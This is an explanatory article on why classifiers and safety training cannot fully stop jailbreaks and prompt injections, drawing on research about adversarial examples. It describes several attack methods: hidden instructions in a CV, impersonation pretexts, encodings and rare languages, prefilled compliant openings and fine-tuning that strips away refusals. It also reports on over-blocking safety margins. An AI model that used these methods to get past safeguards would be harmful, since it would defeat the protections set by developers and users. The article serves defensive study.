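# Why classifiers and safety training cannot block every jailbreak and prompt injection

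## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the defences that learn from examples

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model will read, often a web page, an email or a file, to divert the model from what its user or operator wants it to do. In both cases the attacker only has to get the model to read some text and does not have to break into a computer.

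Developers rely mainly on two defences, guard classifiers and safety training. A guard classifier, or filter, is a separate learned system that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked. Safety training changes the model's own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it refuses harmful requests or ignores injected instructions. These defences make attacks harder, but people who build and assess them doubt that they can ever stop every one. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C saw a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way that SQL injection, an older attack on databases, was.

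### From tokens to a reply

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the reply. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

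P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A prompt generally sets the probability of each possible reply, and chance determines which one the model gives. A model can refuse a request nineteen times and answer it the twentieth. Operators can make these probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature. At the lowest setting, the software always picks the most likely token and the variation almost disappears.

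That one sequence contains everything the model works from. In a typical application it starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or the application's designer. The user's message follows, then any documents or search results the application has fetched, then the reply so far. Markers separate these parts, but the markers are also tokens, and as David C points out, the model only predicts the next token from all of this. Anyone who controls part of the sequence therefore has some influence over the distribution from which the reply comes.

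### The user as attacker, and the third party as attacker

Imagine a bookshop's chatbot whose developer trained it never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer who asks outright gets a polite refusal. The customer then claims to be the novel's editor, checking the last chapter for mistakes, and the chatbot gives away the ending. This jailbreak is harmless, but as in serious cases, the user wants something that the developer wants withheld.

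David C gives an example of prompt injection in which a recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter, who is the model's user, is the victim. The candidate never touches the recruiter's system and only writes a document that it will later process. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also distinguish attacks by a model's primary user from attacks by a third party, and note that third-party attacks often harm the user.

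On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence into French and obeyed the sentence instead. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", a phrase that had already appeared on Twitter that May. Willison pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text in this way. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) reports that "jailbreaking" caught on among users shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The paper introduced *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a source that the model is likely to retrieve while serving somebody else.

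People still use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. In the 2022 translation examples, the person typing was also the attacker, so "direct" prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term when they meant the other. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted and untrusted text. The distinction is clearest in indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text was written by someone other than the person using the model.

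### Where the defences sit

A defended system can check a request at three points. First, an input classifier examines the prompt, and in some systems the retrieved documents too, before the model answers. Second, the model itself may refuse because of its safety training. Third, an output classifier examines the reply, and can do so while the model is still generating it. Willison, summarising Anthropic's work on one such system, notes that its output classifier scores the text at every token, so the software can halt a reply partway through.

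A harmful reply reaches the attacker only if it gets past all three layers. If each layer misses one attack in a hundred, the three together would miss one in a million only if they failed independently. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

### How a guard classifier learns and blocks

A classifier predicts which of a fixed set of categories an input belongs to. A guard classifier may have just two, allowed and blocked. The developer collects a large set of texts and labels each one correctly. Training adjusts the classifier's weights step by step so that its output moves towards 1 on the texts labelled "blocked" and towards 0 on the others. The trained classifier assigns a score to any text, including texts unlike anything in the training set.

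Real attacks are often too scarce to train on, so developers generate synthetic examples. In the Anthropic system that Willison describes, a written list of permitted and restricted content guides this process. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, presented at the security conference SecWest, describes a team that also started with almost no labelled attacks. The team generated harmful prompts across a grid of goals and disguises and used an automated judge to check the labels. It now releases a new version only if that version maintains detection and keeps wrongful blocks within a set limit.

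The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks every text that scores at or above it. A legitimate text that the system blocks is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

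Because attacks are rare among ordinary requests, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, a thousand of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier blocks 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 legitimate requests, which make up more than nine in ten of all the requests it blocks.

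Developers still sometimes choose to block too much. Anthropic describes giving its cybersecurity classifiers a "safety margin" by setting them to trigger even on requests it knows are likely benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe pass. The reasoning is that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary will still reach only harmless requests. For Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users.

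### Refusal as a learned decision

Safety training has no separate score or threshold that an engineer can adjust. In the simplest form, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with useful answers, and adjust its weights to make those replies more probable. Other methods let the model write its own replies and reward the preferable ones. Vassilev and colleagues list a defence against prompt injection that trains a model to rank the parts of its prompt by how much it should trust them.

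The result is still a classifier of a sort. For any prompt x, the probabilities of all the replies that amount to a refusal add up to a total, r(x), between 0 and 1. This total is close to 1 for a blunt request for something dangerous, close to 0 for a request for a soup recipe, and in between for some other prompts. Those intermediate prompts mark a boundary, which the model learned from examples just as the guard classifier learned its own. Treating every reply as either a refusal or an answer simplifies a little, since a model can also answer partly or vaguely, but anyone who measures refusals ends up having to put each reply in one category or the other.

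### What an attack success rate measures

Defences are usually judged by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed, or of the attacker's goals that are met, within a stated number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) shows that this rate depends heavily on the details of its definition. Jailbreak studies generally count goals met, such as getting an answer to a particular forbidden question, but they differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 392 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In one published comparison, a method with a success rate of 89% appeared to beat a rival with 31% on the same model, but the first figure was based on the best of 392 replies per goal and the second on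 a single reply.

Somebody, or more often some program, also has to judge whether each reply counts as a success, and judges err. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study will report on average is

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which jailbreaks succeed half the time against each of two models, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, and one model wrongly looks safer. The list of forbidden questions can also mislead. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would prohibit. A success rate measured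 on such a list, whether high or low, is weak evidence about safety.

### Complete defences and average failure rates

Even a perfectly measured success rate is an average over some collection of attacks, whereas a complete defence stops *every* attack in a stated class while still letting legitimate use through. Legitimate use is part of the definition because a system that blocks everything stops every attack but is useless. A defence might also be complete against one narrow class of attacks and open to all others.

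SQL injection shows that complete defences can exist. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can write text that the database will execute as a command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets it as a command. This works whatever the text contains, so nobody has to anticipate what an attacker might write. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

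A guard classifier gives each text a score and blocks texts that score at or above a threshold. It blocks every attack in a class only if the threshold is no higher than the *lowest* score that any attack in the class receives. A benchmark measures the share of a sample of attacks that the classifier blocks, but an attacker will search outside that sample for attacks that score low. If the classifier blocked all of a thousand randomly drawn attacks, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a thousand attacks *of that kind* get through. We could not conclude anything about other kinds of attack, and even that low failure rate may be enough for a patient attacker. Vassilev and colleagues therefore caution that current evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find.

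People disagree about how much a single failure matters. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, safeguards raised the share of prompt injections that its Claude Opus 4 model withstood from 71% to 89%. Willison called one attack in ten getting through "still really bad", adding that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Anthropic puts more weight on what a failure lets an attacker do. It distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which elicits one specific behaviour, from a universal jailbreak, which elicits a whole class of harmful behaviours with a single strategy, and it treats only the universal kind as the gravest. That seems right for jailbreaks, since one that yields only what any search engine would also yield does little harm. The distinction helps less with prompt injection, where one success can be enough to leak a private file.

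On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after learning of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic, which had an obvious stake in the matter, described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it had turned up as minor. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

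## Why a learned boundary only approximates the intended one

A classifier can flag harmless debugging requests and still let some attacks through. This can happen because the developer never had a precise boundary between harmless requests and attacks in mind, because the labelled examples misrepresent the intended boundary, or because the trained system departs from its labels on inputs unlike its training examples. Research on image classifiers, where people rarely dispute the right answer, shows that this last problem can be hard to fix even when it occurs alone.

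### Vague intentions and imperfect labels

A developer who gives a bookshop's chatbot the precise-sounding instruction "Never reveal how a novel ends" has probably never decided whether the chatbot may mention that the hero returns in a sequel, or whether it may tell the ending to a teacher who is preparing a lesson on the last chapter. The developer has probably also never decided what the chatbot should do if a customer asks, chapter by chapter, which characters are still alive. Each answer gives away little, but all of them together give away the ending.

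A list of household products that are dangerous to mix protects a careful parent but could also help a poisoner. Both may send exactly the same question, and a classifier that sees only the question has to give both the same verdict. That verdict will be wrong for one of them, however well the developer trained the classifier. A classifier that judges one message at a time will also miss harm that arises only when someone combines several answers.

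Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against language models, that "harmful" content has no formal definition. Developers work from general phrases, such as a rule against outputs that can harm others. Applying such a rule to a real reply can take expertise. Non-experts, for example, struggle to judge whether supposed bomb-making instructions would work. What should count as an attack is also unclear. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it obtains harmful text, but learns nothing and exposes no new weakness.

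Annotators or automated judges still have to turn the policy into labels. They could label a borderline text either way, and training treats whichever label they choose as correct. Some judges use cruder rules than the policy. Rando and colleagues note that many count every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless.

Correct labels are also incomplete, because they record whether a sentence should be blocked but not why. Suppose every spoiler in the chatbot's training set names the hero. The rules "block sentences that reveal the ending" and "block sentences about endings that name the hero" both fit those examples perfectly, and nothing in the labels favours the one the developer meant.

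Most of this difficulty goes away with photographs. People generally agree on whether a picture shows a horse or a ship, and a change too small to notice should not turn one into the other. Researchers could therefore define an attack on an image classifier exactly, as a small change to a picture that makes the classifier wrong, and measure how often such attacks succeed.

### The first adversarial examples in deep networks

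A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, this change is the smallest r such that f(x + r) = l. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

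The researchers tried this on networks for handwritten digits, photographs and frames from YouTube videos, and it worked on every image they tried. In one set, the network classified every altered photograph as "ostrich", though the photographs looked the same as the originals. The average change to a pixel in that set was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random changes did far less damage than deliberate ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes around a sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, although such pockets exist close to almost every ordinary image.

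The same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures. In one comparison, digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second network of a different size 20% of the time, while a larger amount of random noise never fooled it. So the errors could not all be accidents of a single training run.

These results also complicate the idea that a trained system is reliable near its training data. The networks did well on new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones, but failed on images that were almost identical to a familiar photograph and that no camera would have produced. Reliability therefore depends on whether an input resembles what the process behind the training data would produce, and attackers produce their inputs by a different process.

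Early explanations blamed the networks' complexity, or overfitting, in which a system memorises quirks of its training set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that the main cause is how *linear* the networks are. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who can change each number in an input by at most ε can make every change push the score in the same direction, moving it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the input has 10,000 numbers, every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the attacker can move the score by 10. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.1. This fits the contrast between deliberate changes and noise, and it shows why inputs made of many numbers are especially exposed.

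### Features that predict well and break easily

Linearity explains how small changes can add up, but not why a network would give weight to patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that those patterns are real and help the network classify ordinary images.

Their definitions use a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly* useful if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for being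 right on average, whichever kind of feature it uses. For example, it rewards using a pattern of faint pixel differences as much as using a pair of ears if both predict "cat" equally well.

To test this, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled to people. They took an image, say of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for every image in the set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

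On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained on the original images got 95.3%. If the alterations had been meaningless glitches of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. The researchers had picked each altered image's new label at random. In another version, they used a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog a cat. The new network still scored 43.7%, even though the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

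That lower figure is the stronger evidence because, with the fixed rule, visible features can only mislead the network, so the accuracy has to come from the faint patterns. With random labels, Gabriel Goh showed in a published response, a little of the accuracy could come from ordinary visible features that the alterations had slightly strengthened.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They made a version of the training images that kept mainly the features a robust network used, then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. That network withstood attacks much better than usual, even though its own training involved no attacks. Reliance on useful but brittle patterns also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since separate networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on the mislabelled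 images, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

The title overstates the case a little. In a footnote, the researchers accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. The two kinds probably need different remedies. Retraining might remove a bug, or at least move it, but it would not remove a brittle pattern that helps classify ordinary images, because training would favor that pattern again.

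A guard classifier trained to block jailbreaks may learn any regularity that separates the blocked texts from the allowed ones in its training set, even one unrelated to harm. The experiments on images show that high accuracy on a test set cannot rule this out, though they do not show how much real guard classifiers depend on such regularities.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) examined whether a tiny error rate could be enough to produce adversarial examples, whatever features a network uses. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), uses a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to determine which sphere the point is on.

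With n = 500, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. Yet a deliberate search found misclassified points on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A classifier gets some share m of the inner sphere wrong. An older theorem about spheres shows that these errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a single round cap, like the ice around a pole. In high dimensions, even a small cap is close to nearly every point on the sphere, although on a globe it would be far from most places.

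The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. If one coordinate is taken as height, with the cap at the top, almost every point is therefore very near the equator. For large n, the height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a share m of the surface must have its edge where a random point is higher with probability m, and that height is

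Φ⁻¹(1 − m) / √n

Φ⁻¹(1 − m) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability m. A typical point is near height zero, so this is roughly its distance to the nearest error. Any other arrangement of the same errors would make that distance shorter on average.

For n = 500 and an error rate m of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(1 − m) is 4.75 and √n is 22.4, which gives a distance of about 0.21. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that two random points on the sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart. A typical point is therefore about seven times closer to an error than to another typical point. The table applies the formula to other cases.

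| Share of points misclassified | 500 dimensions | 5,000 dimensions | 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| One in a million | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.085 | 0.027 |

Improving accuracy helps surprisingly little. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.21 to 0.27. The formula is an approximation, but Gilmer and colleagues checked it against a million sampled points and found a close match. They also trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure both the error rate and the distance to the nearest error, the distance was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate.

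The result does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is possible on this task. A simpler network, whose design suited the problem, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million examples. When the researchers trained it on only a million, most of its 500 coefficients were wrong, although it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then started the network from a perfect boundary and continued to train it. Its average loss, which training minimises, kept falling, but adversarial examples reappeared within a thousand steps.

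The theorem makes the strong assumptions that legitimate inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and that straight-line distance is a sensible measure of how much an attacker has changed an input. It also shows only that errors exist nearby, and an attacker still has to find them. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for the sphere, whatever the shape of the boundary between the classes, and extends the analysis to images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

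But natural data need not be spread out like this. Handwritten digits vary a great deal in a few directions and little in most others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical error region that covered 1% of digit images yet lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. These errors were about five times closer than the geometry required, so geometry alone did not explain how close they were, and there was room for improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

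There is even less reason to apply the numbers to language. Text is a sequence of separate tokens, so it cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no agreed measure of distance between two prompts, and no reason to think that prompts are spread evenly over anything like a sphere. The figure of 0.21 therefore does not apply to any particular guard classifier. But a language system can also pass millions of random tests and still have an error that is easy to reach from almost every legitimate input.

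### Why robust learning can need more data

If errors cause the problem, more training data should help, and it did help on the spheres. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) worked out how much more data a learner might need in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

In the paper's main model, each example is a list of d numbers. One class is centred on a particular list and the other on its negative. The centre's entries are typically about 1 in size, but each entry of an example also includes random noise whose size is proportional to the fourth root of d. For d = 10,000, the noise can be several times larger than the signal. A single entry is therefore weak evidence of the class, but all the entries together are strong evidence because the signal accumulates and most of the noise cancels.

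One labelled example is enough to learn this task in the ordinary sense. The learner uses the example's entries as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing their signs if the example came from the negative class. With high probability, this classifier misclassifies at most 1% of new examples.

The learned weights are mostly noise copied from the one training example. This noise is harmless on ordinary inputs because it is unrelated to the noise in those inputs. But an attacker who can shift every entry by a small amount ε can push each one against the sign of its weight, and so gains from all 10,000 weights, including the meaningless ones. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the weights and leaves the attacker less to exploit. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d.

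Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other method could do much better. With fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm produces a classifier that an attacker can defeat about half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, raising d from 100 to 10,000 numbers per example multiplies the data needed for robust learning by about ten, while ordinary learning still needs a single example.

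The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry is either +1 or −1. A classifier can first round each entry to the nearer value, which undoes any small shift, so it no longer needs extra data. Pictures of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why early defences did so well on them. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, also reports that the amount of extra data needed depends on how the data are distributed.

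Colour photographs behaved more like the harder model. In 2018, a network trained to resist attacks correctly classified essentially all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images, which it had not seen during training.

Nobody has established which of the two models text resembles more. The easier model is easy because rounding removes the attacker's change. No comparable step would turn every rewording of a request back into the original, so text may not resemble the easier model even though tokens are discrete. Real attacks to train on are scarce, so a need for much more data would directly affect developers of guard classifiers.

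### The record on images after more than a decade

The most successful defence for images has been adversarial training, in which the network practises on attacked images. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss L, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

average over (x, y) of [ the maximum, over every permitted change δ, of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

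Adversarial training takes several times more computation than ordinary training because it searches for a damaging change to each image at every step. Developers also have to specify in advance which changes to permit. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, so each colour value may move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks of this size. An ordinarily trained network gets 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right and none of the attacked ones. An influential version of adversarial training from 2018 reached 44.04% under attack. The current record is 73.71%, from a network that gets 93.68% of unaltered images right. A later entry initially scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%.

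*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the record, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Scores are lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best network on RobustBench correctly classifies 42.66% of attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 30 defended networks average 46.69% on ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs, against changes half as large.

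Making networks more robust has also tended to make them less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The defended networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the task. Only two were more accurate than their counterparts, by less than half a point. This loss is expected from the work on non-robust features, since a network that stops using brittle patterns also loses the information in them. The trade-off may be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which ordinary training produces a brittle classifier and adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

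More computing power seems unlikely to close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images for a task whose original training set contains 50,000. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. From this they projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The projection assumes the methods of the time, so a better algorithm could overturn it.

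People would also make mistakes on this test. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy would be about 90% if they got all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images to be invalid, either because they no longer showed anything recognisable or because they now seemed to show something else. With those images removed, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The study is very small and its participants were all insiders, but the result means that part of the network's apparent failure comes from the benchmark. The benchmark assumes that no permitted change can alter the correct label, so even for photographs its labels only approximate what people intend.

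Resistance to small changes also does not guarantee that a network sorts images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion after examining ImageNet networks trained to withstand such changes. A network can be stable around every training image and still draw its boundary where people would not, further from those images.

### What carries over to text

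Rando and colleagues identify several ways in which defending a language model is harder than defending an image classifier. Researchers limit attacks on image classifiers to small changes because a large change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, can change the correct answer. Developers want a language model never to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Without that limit, adversarial training has no complete set of permitted changes to search, and developers who retrain language models on attacks mostly use ones that have already succeeded. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee available for some image classifiers, also requires a stated limit on the attacker's changes.

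Automated search for attacks is much less efficient on text than on images. An image can be changed in tiny steps, and a computer can calculate which step will do the most damage, whereas words change in jumps. Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find stronger attacks on text than programs do. This hinders attackers, but it also hinders defenders, who need strong automated attacks to test their own systems. When a search finds no attack, they cannot tell whether the defence is sound or the search was weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release, regularly misses failures that appear later.

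Researchers have not fully solved the image problem, even though its labels are clear and its attacker is tightly limited. This is evidence, though not proof, that more examples and more training alone will not produce a complete defence for language models. The image scores cannot be used to predict how often a jailbreak will succeed. Attackers on the image benchmark have full knowledge of the network's weights, which attackers of a commercial service normally lack. The image classifier must also name the right class for every picture, whereas the developer of a guard classifier can have it block whenever it is unsure, gaining some robustness in exchange for more false positives.

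## Safety training as a boundary inside the model

A guard classifier can stop a harmful reply after the model has written it, while safety training has to make the model unlikely to write it. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its abilities, including some they would rather it lacked. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. This later training rewards the model for refusing whether or not it could still have answered, so the underlying knowledge may remain.

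Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how easily that knowledge comes back. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta has published. It complied with 1.5% of harmful instructions on a standard test. They then trained it further on 100 harmful questions paired with answers, and after six updates to its weights it complied with 87.9%. Six updates could hardly have taught the model so much about so many subjects, so most of the knowledge must already have been there. This method requires access to the weights, or to a service for retraining the model, so it is not a jailbreak in the sense used here. But a prompt can have a similar effect if it pushes the probabilities of the model's replies back towards what they were before safety training.

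### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of how prompts do this, proposes two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. They also penalise it for refusing harmless requests. Some prompts exploit this by making a refusal look like a failure to help. The bookshop customer who claimed to be the novel's editor did this by presenting a request for the ending as ordinary work that an assistant should support.

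Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. During pretraining, a model may learn to read a rare language or an encoding that turns sentences into strings of letters and digits. If no safety example used that language or encoding, the model can understand a harmful request written in it without having learned to refuse one. Adversarial examples exploit a similar gap in image classifiers.

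Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the most capable models. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red-teaming, which safety training had ample opportunity to cover, and 317 others that both models refused when asked directly. Attacks based on the two ideas drew an on-topic reply to all 32, and to more than 96% of the requests overall. A control experiment supported the explanation. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack to encourage a refusal instead of ruling it out, GPT-4 complied with none of the requests. The researchers did not score the replies for accuracy, and developers have long since replaced both models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

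The argument about scale has held up better. Wei and colleagues pointed out that making a model larger does not remove the conflict between its training objectives. A more capable model can also read more kinds of text, so unless developers broaden its safety training to match, it can carry out more requests that it has not learned to refuse.

Later researchers have kept the two categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment as evidence for mismatched generalisation, in which the researchers combined techniques that a model resists individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are still not sufficiently understood. That caution seems fair. Almost any successful jailbreak fits one category or the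 other, so the categories are useful for sorting attacks but not much help in predicting which ones will work.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues identified a more specific weakness. If a harmful reply has to begin by complying with the request, its probability is a product of two factors:

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

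Safety training can make harmful replies very rare just by making compliant openings rare. Suppose it cuts the chance of a compliant opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the chance of harm after such an opening at 0.8. The probability of a harmful reply falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, so the model looks 500 times safer in ordinary testing. But if anything causes the reply to start with a compliant opening, the chance of harm is still 80%.

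To test whether real models behaved like this, the researchers compared the safety-trained and pretrained-only versions of Llama 2 and of Gemma, a small model from Google. For each token in a set of harmful answers, they measured how far the two versions' probabilities differed. The differences were much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

The safety-trained Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the test's 330 harmful instructions. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each reply with an apology and a refusal.

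Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. The example refusals that people write begin refusing immediately. When a model learns from rewards for its own replies, it soon refuses from the first word too, and after that it almost never produces a partly harmful reply that a penalty could correct.

The safety-trained Llama model therefore often failed to recover once an answer had started harmfully. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. This also helps explain why repeated sampling can get past a refusal, since a single response that opens harmfully may be enough.

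Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins, breaks off and turns into a refusal. With 40 tokens supplied, the rate of harmful replies fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and the model's score on a test of general usefulness dropped only slightly. The training helped less against strings of characters that a program had optimised to defeat the model. On one set of requests, the success rate of those attacks fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the refusals. A separate method, which limits how far later training can shift the first few tokens, reduced the success rate of such retraining from 88.9% to 4.6%.

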